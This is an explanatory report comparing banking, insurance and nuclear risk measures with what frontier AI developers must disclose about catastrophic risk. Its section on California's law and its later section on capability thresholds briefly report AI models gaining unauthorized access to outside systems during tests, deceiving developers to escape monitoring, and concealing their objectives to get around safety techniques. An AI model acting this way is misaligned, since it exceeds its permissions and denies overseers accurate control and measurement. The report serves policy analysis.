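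The figures for separate risks are also difficult to combine. The first takeaway on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and without one, the separate figures are compatible with any overall chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to 100%.

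An outsider could not refute even the highest of these estimates within the period it covers. If the chance of a catastrophe of that kind is 21.5% over five years, there is still a 78.5% chance that none occurs in that time. The estimate corresponds to about 4.7% a year, and if that rate is constant, it would take about 62 years without a catastrophe to reject the estimate at 95% confidence.

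## How do banking, insurance and nuclear safety report extreme losses?

Bank and insurance regulators mostly use VaR or expected shortfall at a single confidence level, while safety regulators look at how often accidents of a given severity happen. These methods all depend on records of past losses or of failures in parts of a system. Where records are missing, financial rules often use a scenario instead of statistics.

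| Field | Main figure | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading, Basel standard | 97.5% ES | 10 to 120 days | Setting capital |
| US company filings, Item 305 | Table, sensitivity analysis or VaR | Up to one year | Informing investors |
| EU insurance, Solvency II | 99.5% VaR | One year | Setting capital |
| Swiss insurance, Swiss Solvency Test | 99% ES | One year | Setting capital |
| Nuclear and industrial safety | Accident frequency by severity | Per year, for one reactor or site | Licensing and planning |

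### Bank capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes standards that national authorities then turn into law. Its older rules set capital for trading losses with a ten-day 99% VaR. According to the Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), the market stress of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in those rules. The same document gives "prudent capture of 'tail risk'" as the reason for switching to ES. The Committee also stopped assuming a ten-day horizon for every asset, because some assets become hard to trade in a crisis.

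The new measure changes little for normally distributed losses, since the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. But for a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million, the same ES is $35 million and the same VaR is $21.5 million.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank estimates ES over ten days, then scales it up for assets that take longer to sell or hedge, using horizons of up to 120 days. ES grows with the square root of the horizon, so a portfolio that depends entirely on 120-day factors has an ES about 3.5 times its ten-day figure. This rule suits independent losses with a finite variance. If a developer's monthly losses were independent with a Pareto tail of α = 0.7, the yearly VaR at very high levels would be about 35 times the monthly one, whereas the square-root rule would give about 3.5 times.

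The bank calibrates expected shortfall (ES) to data from a crisis. It looks back to at least 2007 and picks the 12 months in which its present portfolio would have lost the most. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% consists of about six overlapping ten-day periods. If the bank just replays the price changes from those 12 months, ES averages the losses beyond the 97.5% level but includes no loss larger than those changes would cause.

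The Committee also limits how far a bank can rely on different risks offsetting each other. The requirement is the average of the ES under the bank's own correlations and the sum of separate ES figures for interest rates, shares, commodities, currencies and credit spreads. If the two figures are $60 million and $100 million, the requirement is $80 million.

VaR remains in use for default risk and for backtesting. Supervisors compare a bank's one-day 99% VaR with its results over 250 trading days. If the model is correct, losses should exceed VaR on about 2.5 of those days. Up to four exceedances leave the bank in the green zone. Five or more raise the multiplier on its capital requirement, and with ten or more the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model. A correct model stays in the green zone about 89% of the time, but a model with twice as many exceedances as expected still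 stays there 44% of the time. The Basel Committee chose a one-day horizon because traders change their positions too much over longer periods for the comparison to be meaningful.

Under the Basel Committee's *Market risk* standard, banks that use their own models must publish their latest, average, highest and lowest ES every quarter, along with the number of backtesting exceptions and a comparison of VaR with actual gains and losses. Readers therefore get a capital figure that reflects the tail (ES) and a figure they can check against results (VaR). This combination is attractive, but it depends on trading desks producing new results every day.

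The Committee's standard still contained these rules in August 2026, but countries have been slow to adopt them. Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Basel III the Expanded Risk Based Approach* describes the American version as a proposal. The EU and the UK have postponed the new capital requirements for market risk until at least January 2027. Many banks therefore still calculate their capital from VaR.

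### Company filings in the United States

Item 305 of Regulation S-K is closer in purpose to a public report on AI risk, because it requires disclosure without setting a capital level. The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced it in 1997 to help investors evaluate how exposed a company is to market risk, such as changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices (SEC 1997).

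The SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013) gives companies three options:

- a table of contract terms and fair values from which readers can work out future cash flows
- a sensitivity analysis, which gives the loss from a hypothetical market change, normally of at least 10%
- VaR, normally at a level of 95% or higher

A company may choose a different option for each type of risk. The $10 million currency position from an earlier section had a one-day 95% VaR of $87,450. Its ten-day 99% VaR would be about $390,000, and a 10% fall in the exchange rate would cost $1 million. The rule appears to allow the company to report any of these three figures for the same position.

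Other parts of the rule make the figures easier to interpret. Companies must describe their model and its assumptions, discuss material limitations, and summarize the previous year's risk. If they materially change their method, they must explain why and provide comparable figures for both years. Companies that use VaR must also publish some history, such as how often actual losses exceeded VaR.

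*SEC Market Risk Disclosures* (2001) warns that letting companies choose their formats and assumptions may make the disclosures harder for analysts to use. It shows that analysts can calculate sensitivity and VaR figures from the tabular format, using the same assumptions for every company. Publishing the underlying data is therefore more useful than publishing only the company's preferred summary.

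Evidence is mixed on how informative the VaR figures are. Philippe Jorion found in 2002 that American banks' disclosed VaRs helped predict how variable their trading revenues would be. In 2008, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang reported that six Canadian banks had greatly overstated their VaRs. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on only two of 7,354 trading days, compared with about 74 expected if the VaRs had been correct. Pérignon and Daniel Smith found in 2010 that VaRs from historical simulation, the most common method among large international banks, contained little information about later volatility. These studies concern ordinary trading results, so even Jorion's favourable finding is weak evidence that VaR would inform readers about catastrophes.

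Item 305 of Regulation S-K remains in force but may change. It still appears in a February 2026 copy of the federal code (CustomsMobile, *Financial Information*). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins invited suggestions for removing immaterial disclosures, and Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* names Item 305 as a possible target. According to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), reforms of the regulation's risk requirements are still to come.

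### Insurers and natural catastrophes

Solvency II, the EU's law on insurance supervision, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. The requirement is the 99.5% VaR of the fall in the insurer's own funds, which are roughly its assets minus its liabilities. A revised directive, which applies from 30 January 2027, keeps this level. The Swiss Solvency Test instead uses the 99% ES over one year.

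Both figures describe the worst 1% of years. Solvency II uses the median loss in those years, and the Swiss test uses the mean. Kou and Peng recommended the first measure, called median shortfall, for banks. The difference between the two is small for normally distributed losses but large for heavy-tailed ones. The Pareto losses in the table have a minimum of $1 billion.

| Distribution of annual losses | 99.5% VaR | 99% ES |
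|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation $1 billion | $2.58 billion | $2.67 billion |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $14.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $34.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $124 billion | $724 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1 | $200 billion | infinite |

An insurer rarely faces the last row because its policies usually have limits.

For storms and earthquakes, insurers get their loss distributions from catastrophe models. A model might simulate 10,000 years of hurricanes, estimate the wind speed and damage at each insured building, and apply the terms of each policy. Sorting the simulated years by their losses produces an exceedance curve. Insurers usually label points on this curve by return period, which is 1 divided by the annual exceedance probability. A 1-in-200-year loss x therefore satisfies

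P(L > x) = 1/200 = 0.5% = 1 − 99.5%

so x is the 99.5% annual VaR. In the simulation it is roughly the 50th largest annual loss. The name can mislead people into expecting such a loss on a 200-year schedule. If years are independent, the chance of exceeding it at least once is about 5% in 10 years and 63% in 200 years.

Catastrophe models produce an aggregate curve, which covers the total loss in a year, and an occurrence curve, which covers the largest single event in a year. Two $600 million disasters in the same year exceed $1 billion on the aggregate curve but not on the occurrence curve. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so a developer would need an occurrence curve to match the law and an aggregate curve to show the total danger.

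Systematic records of Atlantic hurricanes begin in 1851, so they are too short to estimate even a 1-in-200-year loss directly. Simulating 10,000 years of hurricanes adds no observations, so modellers fill the gap with meteorology and engineering studies of how buildings fail. An AI developer could also simulate 10,000 years of attacks, but it would have no comparable science for estimating how often people attack or how often they succeed.

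### Nuclear and industrial safety

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with older dangerous industries, reports that American nuclear operators must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large-release frequency below 1 in 1 million. "Must" is probably too strong, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety policy treats such numbers as goals. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

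Operators estimate these frequencies by breaking accidents into steps. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 50 years, and each of its two backup generators fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all power once in 500,000 years. Engineers have some data on each factor because they can test generators. But a flood can disable several generators at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011, and an estimate that assumes independence is then far too low. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards has the same problem if one attack technique defeats them all.

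The world's nuclear plants have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record allows only a crude comparison with the American goal, because designs differ and one tsunami caused three of the five accidents. Checking the 1-in-1-million figure would take about 3 million reactor-years without a large release.

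Safety analysts also plot frequency–fatality curves, which are exceedance curves for deaths that give the yearly frequency F, rather than the probability, of accidents that kill N or more people. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen led for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published such curves for 100 reactors and compared nuclear accidents with meteorite strikes. A review group under Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. A full curve can mislead readers as badly as a single number if it has no credible error range.

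Some regulators have drawn limits on these curves. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating a risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point into the line F = 0.01/N. Dutch planners long used a much steeper guideline, F = 0.001/N², though planning rules in force since 2024 rely more on zones around hazardous sites. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the British line allows 1 in 100,000 years and the Dutch line allows 1 in a billion years.

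These slopes correspond to tail indices of 1 and 2. A risk exactly on the British line would have an infinite expected number of deaths if population were unlimited. With a population of 8 billion, the expected number is about 0.2 a year. The steeper Dutch line reflects a stronger aversion to large accidents, a value judgement that cannot be derived from accident data.

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that limit lines lead to unreasonable decisions, because a site fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, however safe it is otherwise. Suppose site A has a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of killing exactly 50 people and no other risk. It fails the British test. Site B passes because its curve stays just below the line at every death toll up to 5,000, but its expected number of deaths is about seven times as high. Every risk-averse person would prefer site A, so the limit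 violates second-order dominance. It does respect first-order dominance, because lowering a site's curve can never make the site fail.

A limit for each site also leaves the total risk across sites uncontrolled. A hundred sites that each just meet the British limit would together have an accident with at least 50 deaths about once every 50 years. A limit for each AI model or developer would have the same problem.

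### When there are no records

For market risks with too little price data, Basel's rules require a bank to calculate its loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the 97.5% standard for ordinary risks. If the supervisor does not accept the scenario, the bank must use its maximum possible loss. This penalty is workable for a bond, which can lose no more than its value, but the maximum loss from an AI catastrophe may be unknown or so large that every developer would report the same number.

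Solvency II prescribes some scenarios. Under its standard formula for fire risk, an insurer assumes the total loss of its largest concentration of insured buildings within a radius of 200 metres, and does not have to estimate how often this happens. The Swiss test can instead give a scenario a probability and add it to the modelled distribution, which makes the judgement about frequency explicit.

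Regulators could similarly ask every developer to estimate the harm if thieves stole its most capable model and used it for a specified cyberattack. Using the same scenario would make the estimates easier to compare, and developers could prepare them without any history of catastrophes. But each estimate would assume that the theft had happened, so a developer with excellent security could report the same figure as one with almost none. To show that difference, developers would also need to publish their estimates of the chance of theft.

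## What must frontier AI developers disclose today?

Neither the three state laws nor the EU's rules require a frontier developer to publish a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by a minimum size of harm, but require developers only to summarize how they assessed it. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words.

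| | What developers report | Who receives it | How often | Is a number required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Public | Framework reviewed yearly, summaries at each release | No |
| | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Public and a new state office | From 1 January 2027 | No |
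| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit | Public, emergency agency and attorney general | Audits yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and a report on each model | EU AI Office, with some summaries for the public | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Probability and severity, in words or numbers |

### California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest requirements on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA, these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside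 evaluators.

The law does not specify what form those results must take. A developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it chooses them itself, so a result can be a probability, a test score or a sentence.

A separate summary covers risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The public does not see it, because it goes to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence and is exempt from California's public records law.

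Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the office's first yearly report on these incidents as due on 1 January 2027. Developers' reports could eventually provide the data on smaller losses that analysts need to estimate the tail of the loss distribution, but the office will publish only anonymized totals.

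The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. On those facts, it seems none of the four cases would have been reportable under SB 53, although events of this kind happen often enough to tally.

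SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. This rule may discourage developers from publishing numerical estimates, because "1 in 10,000 a year" is easier to challenge as false than "low". The good-faith exception should protect an honest estimate, but a cautious lawyer would probably still prefer a verbal description.

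### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the Act with California's law. They lowered the threshold for a critical harm from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, in the original bill, to California's threshold of more than 50. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

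The most important difference from California may be the regulator. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, which use VaR and similar measures every day. If any American regulator were to ask developers for a risk figure, this office would be a natural candidate, though the Act does not require it to do so.

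Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The duty to publish a framework also starts in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

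The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the framework requirements, not how large the risk is. If the developer commits in its framework to running certain tests before release, the auditor can check whether it ran them. The auditor can verify an estimate of risk only if the framework contains one.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, to make it easier to verify what developers claim about their models. A researcher could then collect every developer's summaries automatically. But if one company reports "low" risk and another "moderate", software can't determine whether the risks differ or the companies just use different words.

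Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because the state requires disclosure and leaves the judgement to the public. The general approach is similar, but the SEC's market risk rule gives companies a choice of three numerical formats and makes them explain any change of method, and the Illinois law has no equivalent.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is closer to the language of risk measures than anything in the state laws. For the most capable general-purpose models, it adds systemic risk. This covers significant effects on the EU market, and foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

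Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see much less than the AI Office.

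Signatories of the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. They may express the estimate as a single rating such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", a pair of numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, or a full probability distribution. The AI Office could work out at least part of an exceedance curve from the numerical ranges or the distribution. A single rating would also comply with the Code, but it would give the Office almost no information about the tail.

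The Code requires signatories to decide whether a risk is acceptable using tiers defined by what a model can do. They may add numerical estimates of risk to these tiers but do not have to.

### What the legal line measures

New York and Illinois share California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. All three laws cover only foreseeable and material risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that they have the same exclusions, such as harm from information that was already publicly available in a similar form.

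The number that fits this definition is an exceedance probability, or rather a combination of two. Let N be the number of people killed or seriously injured in an incident and D the property damage. The law is then concerned with the probability that some incident has

N > 50 or D > $1 billion

If the yearly chance of passing the first limit is 0.3% and of passing the second is 0.2%, the chance of passing at least one is between 0.3% and 0.5%, depending on how often the same incident passes both.

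Unlike ES and R, this probability is always finite, so a developer could report it without assuming a maximum loss or fitting a tail far beyond the line. But it doesn't measure how far beyond the line a loss may go, so the definition treats two developers alike even if their chances of a much larger loss differ. Suppose each has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an incident with more than $1 billion in damage, and the damage beyond that point follows a Pareto tail, with α = 2 for the first developer and α = 0.7 for the second. The yearly chance of more than $1 trillion in damage is then 1 in a billion for the first and about 1 in 126,000 for the second.

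Turning the definition into a figure would require several decisions that the laws do not make:

- **The period.** The definition refers to a single incident but not to a year, so a developer could report the risk for one year or for a model's whole life.
- **The meaning of "material".** None of the laws gives a probability below which a risk stops being material, so a developer can leave out a risk that it considers remote.
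- **The kind of damage.** A cyberattack that stops payments for a week might cost far more than $1 billion in lost business, but it is unclear how much of that would count as damage to property or loss of it.

The word "foreseeable" creates a deeper problem, because it is hard to apply to the unimagined catastrophes that concern Carpenter and colleagues. A figure that followed the definition exactly would therefore leave out part of the risk. This may be sensible in a law with penalties, since a company cannot assess what it cannot imagine, but it makes the figure incomplete as a measure of the total danger.

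### What developers publish

Developers' own reports contain more detail than the laws require, but they rarely give a probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which describe how its models could cause a catastrophe and why it believes its safeguards are adequate. In a pilot report from October 2025, it examined the risk that its models would take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low", though not negligible. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning and broadly agreed with the conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the same rating to the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, but said the risk was higher than for earlier models.

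That second report shows the weakness of verbal ratings, since the rating stayed the same even though the risk went up. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the increase, but a reader cannot tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, or whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

One remedy is to define the words as ranges of probability. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A scale for AI catastrophes would need much finer divisions among low probabilities, because the panel's lowest category includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

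OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorted models by capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no probability of harm on that scale. Before release, a model at the High level needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework did not quantify.

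OpenAI's threshold is also much higher than California's. If damage beyond $1 billion follows a Pareto tail with α = 0.7, incidents above $1 billion would be about 40 times as common as those above $200 billion. A company could therefore honestly conclude that severe harm, by its own definition, is very unlikely, even though catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, is not.

A capability level also doesn't imply a particular probability of harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Readers could learn from the level which safeguards OpenAI would apply, but very little about how likely OpenAI thought an attack was.

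Developers increasingly justify releases with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's reports on its safeguards play a similar role. These arguments may include figures, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. Such figures help estimate risk, but the risk that remains after a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests can be large or small, depending on how many people make them and what they could do with responses to the other 1%.

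Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the vocabulary of risk measures. In the September 2025 version, several of its thresholds, called critical capability levels, depend on whether a model could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". If "expected harm" has its statistical meaning, this is the increase in the mean loss, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it and does not say how much of an increase would be too much. For economic losses with a tail index of 1 or less, the mean would be infinite with or without the model, so the increase would be undefined. The phrase may well be meant more loosely, as harm that a reasonable person would anticipate.

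All three companies describe either a size of harm or a likelihood, and none of these documents gives numbers for both. A reader would have to guess the missing number to plot a single point on an exceedance curve.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in the prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

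Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledges this concern among its own staff. The press has quoted many such passages, but none with a probability of catastrophe or an estimate of its size. The closest to an estimate of size is Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Investors can at least infer that Anthropic does not expect insurance to limit its losses.

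Nolan also mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is his own public estimate about AI in general, so it would not be a disclosure about Anthropic's models even if it appeared in the prospectus. The estimate also has no time period. Spread evenly over ten years, it would mean about 1% to 3% a year, and over fifty years about 0.2% to 0.6% a year.

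Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Mills calls it unusually candid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a filing can contain many warnings without indicating how likely any of them is to come true.

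A prospectus describes the risk to shareholders, so it is a poor guide to the risk to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that an accident involving another company's AI could bring a public backlash and strict regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. For an investor, that may matter as much as a far deadlier accident. thezvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Because their liability is limited, shareholders have no financial reason to ask how much worse a catastrophe could get once it has ruined the company.

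OpenAI has also started the process of selling shares, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that it filed confidentially. Its filing therefore gave the public no description of catastrophic risk to compare with Anthropic's.

### The dispute over numerical thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the terms of the debate over whether developers should commit to a numerical limit on risk. A risk threshold is the level at which risk becomes too high, for example a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

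They consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two, because people care about capabilities mainly for the harm that may follow. A numerical limit also lets outsiders compare AI with other dangerous technologies. It makes it more obvious when a company relaxes its standards after a model has crossed them, because a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is easier to see than a change in what the company means by "severe harm".

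They object that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to rely on such limits. An estimate with a central value of 1 in 20,000 a year and the 54-fold range of the earlier three-factor example would run from about 1 in 147,000 to 1 in 2,700, so the risk could be above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of staying within that limit, the developer would need a central estimate of about 1 in 73,000. Few models would clearly pass or fail such a test, and a company under commercial pressure could choose the assumptions that made its model pass.

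Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. If 50 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 500,000. If safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 25,000. The developer then has to work out which capability would raise the chance by that much and test for it before release.

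This is a sensible procedure, but it still depends on uncertain estimates. If a threshold is based on an estimate that 50 groups would make the attempt, but 500 would, it allows ten times the intended risk. Someone who sees only the threshold cannot find the mistake, because the estimated number of groups is not stated with it. Capability thresholds look firmer than risk estimates partly because their weakest assumptions are not visible.

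Capability tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because testers who fail to make a model do something dangerous may not have tried hard enough. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. If that happens, capability thresholds will become harder to test for with each generation of models, which would weaken their main advantage.

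*Risk Tiers*, a 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, aims to replace the tiers that companies each define for themselves with a shared set. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues distinguishes risk analysis from risk evaluation, which greatly weakens the objection to disclosing numerical estimates. An estimate that is too rough to decide whether a model should be released can still be worth publishing if its range is included. A yearly chance of between 1 in 147,000 and 1 in 2,700 is very imprecise, but it is much more informative than "very low".

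Officials and journalists might still quote the middle of the range and forget the rest. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its assumptions beside the result and stating that it does not base release decisions on the figure. The EU's Code already allows this, since signatories may give the AI Office numerical ranges while still defining their tiers by capability. The state laws allow it too. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a provision that encourages, but does not require, developers to go beyond industry best practice in what they disclose.

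## What would each measure reveal about three developers?

The three hypothetical developers in this example have the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe but very different chances of causing an enormous one. A regulator who saw only their 99% VaR or their Foster–Hart riskiness, R, could not tell them apart. Exceedance probabilities at several loss sizes would rank them correctly.

### The example

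Each developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise causes no loss. The loss to other people from a catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 billion and a tail index α of 3 for developer A, 1.5 for B and 0.8 for C. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a similar loss distribution in a toy model, with no loss until an AI system crosses a critical threshold and a heavy tail beyond it.

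With x in billions of dollars, the exceedance probability is

P(L > x) = 0.005 × x^(−α), for x of 1 or more

A higher α lowers the probability of a loss exceeding any given size above $1 billion. A therefore dominates B in the first-order sense, and B dominates C. A sound measure should give A the lowest figure and C the highest.

The VaR formula for Pareto losses now includes the chance of a catastrophe:

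VaR_p = (0.005 / (1 − p))^(1/α)

This holds only for levels above 99.5%, because at lower levels the VaR is zero. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) similarly limits its VaR formula to probabilities small enough to fall within the Pareto tail. At levels above 99.5%, the expected shortfall is again VaR_p × α / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

The standard deviation comes from the averages of L² and L:

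SD = √[0.005 × α/(α − 2) − (0.005 × α/(α − 1))²], for α above 2

| | A (α = 3) | B (α = 1.5) | C (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% VaR | $1.71 billion | $2.92 billion | $7.48 billion |
| 99.9% ES | $2.56 billion | $8.77 billion | infinite |
| Standard deviation | $0.122 billion | infinite | infinite |
| Chance of at least $1 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 1,260 |
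| Chance of more than $100 billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Chance of more than $1 trillion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 50,000 |

### What each figure hides

The 99% VaR is zero for all three because 0.5% is below the 1% limit. The 99.9% VaR ranks the developers correctly but greatly understates how much they differ. C's figure is about 4.4 times A's, but C's chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage is about 25,000 times A's.

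ES separates the developers better. Even at the 99% level, where VaR is zero, ES is $0.75 billion for A and $1.5 billion for B. C's ES is infinite, which correctly ranks C last, but it would stay infinite even if C became safer.

Standard deviation ranks A as the safest but cannot distinguish B from C, although C is about 126 times as likely as B to cause more than $1 trillion in damage. A's standard deviation of $122 million is also easy to misread. It is far below the cost of A's smallest catastrophe because A has no loss in 99.5% of years.

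Faugeras and Pagès (2021) explain in *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* why different single-number measures miss different information. VaR controls the probability of a loss but not its size, the maximum loss gives a size but no probability, and ES mixes the two. They propose publishing two numbers, a typical size m and a probability p. They obtain the pair by replacing the real distribution with the closest one that has only two outcomes, no loss or a loss of m.

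"Closest" here means the smallest average squared change in the losses, so every loss above m/2 moves to m and every smaller one moves to zero. For A, the result is a 0.5% chance of losing $1.5 billion, which is a fair summary. But the definition requires a finite variance, so B and C have no such pair.

### Adding a cap and a gain

R and the Aumann–Serrano index are not finite for any of the three developers as they stand, because the losses have no upper limit and no gains to offset them. Suppose, then, that we count every loss above $1 trillion as exactly $1 trillion, and that each developer gains $10 billion every year. With a cap of K billion dollars, the mean annual loss before the gain is

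0.005 × [1 + (1 − K^(1−α)) / (α − 1)]

R and the Aumann–Serrano index, R_AS, solve their usual equations for the net gain g = 10 − min(L, K):

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0 and E[exp(−g/R_AS)] = 1

| | Cap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual loss | $1 trillion | $7.5 million | $14.7 million | $79.5 million |
| | $10 trillion | $7.5 million | $14.9 million | $138 million |
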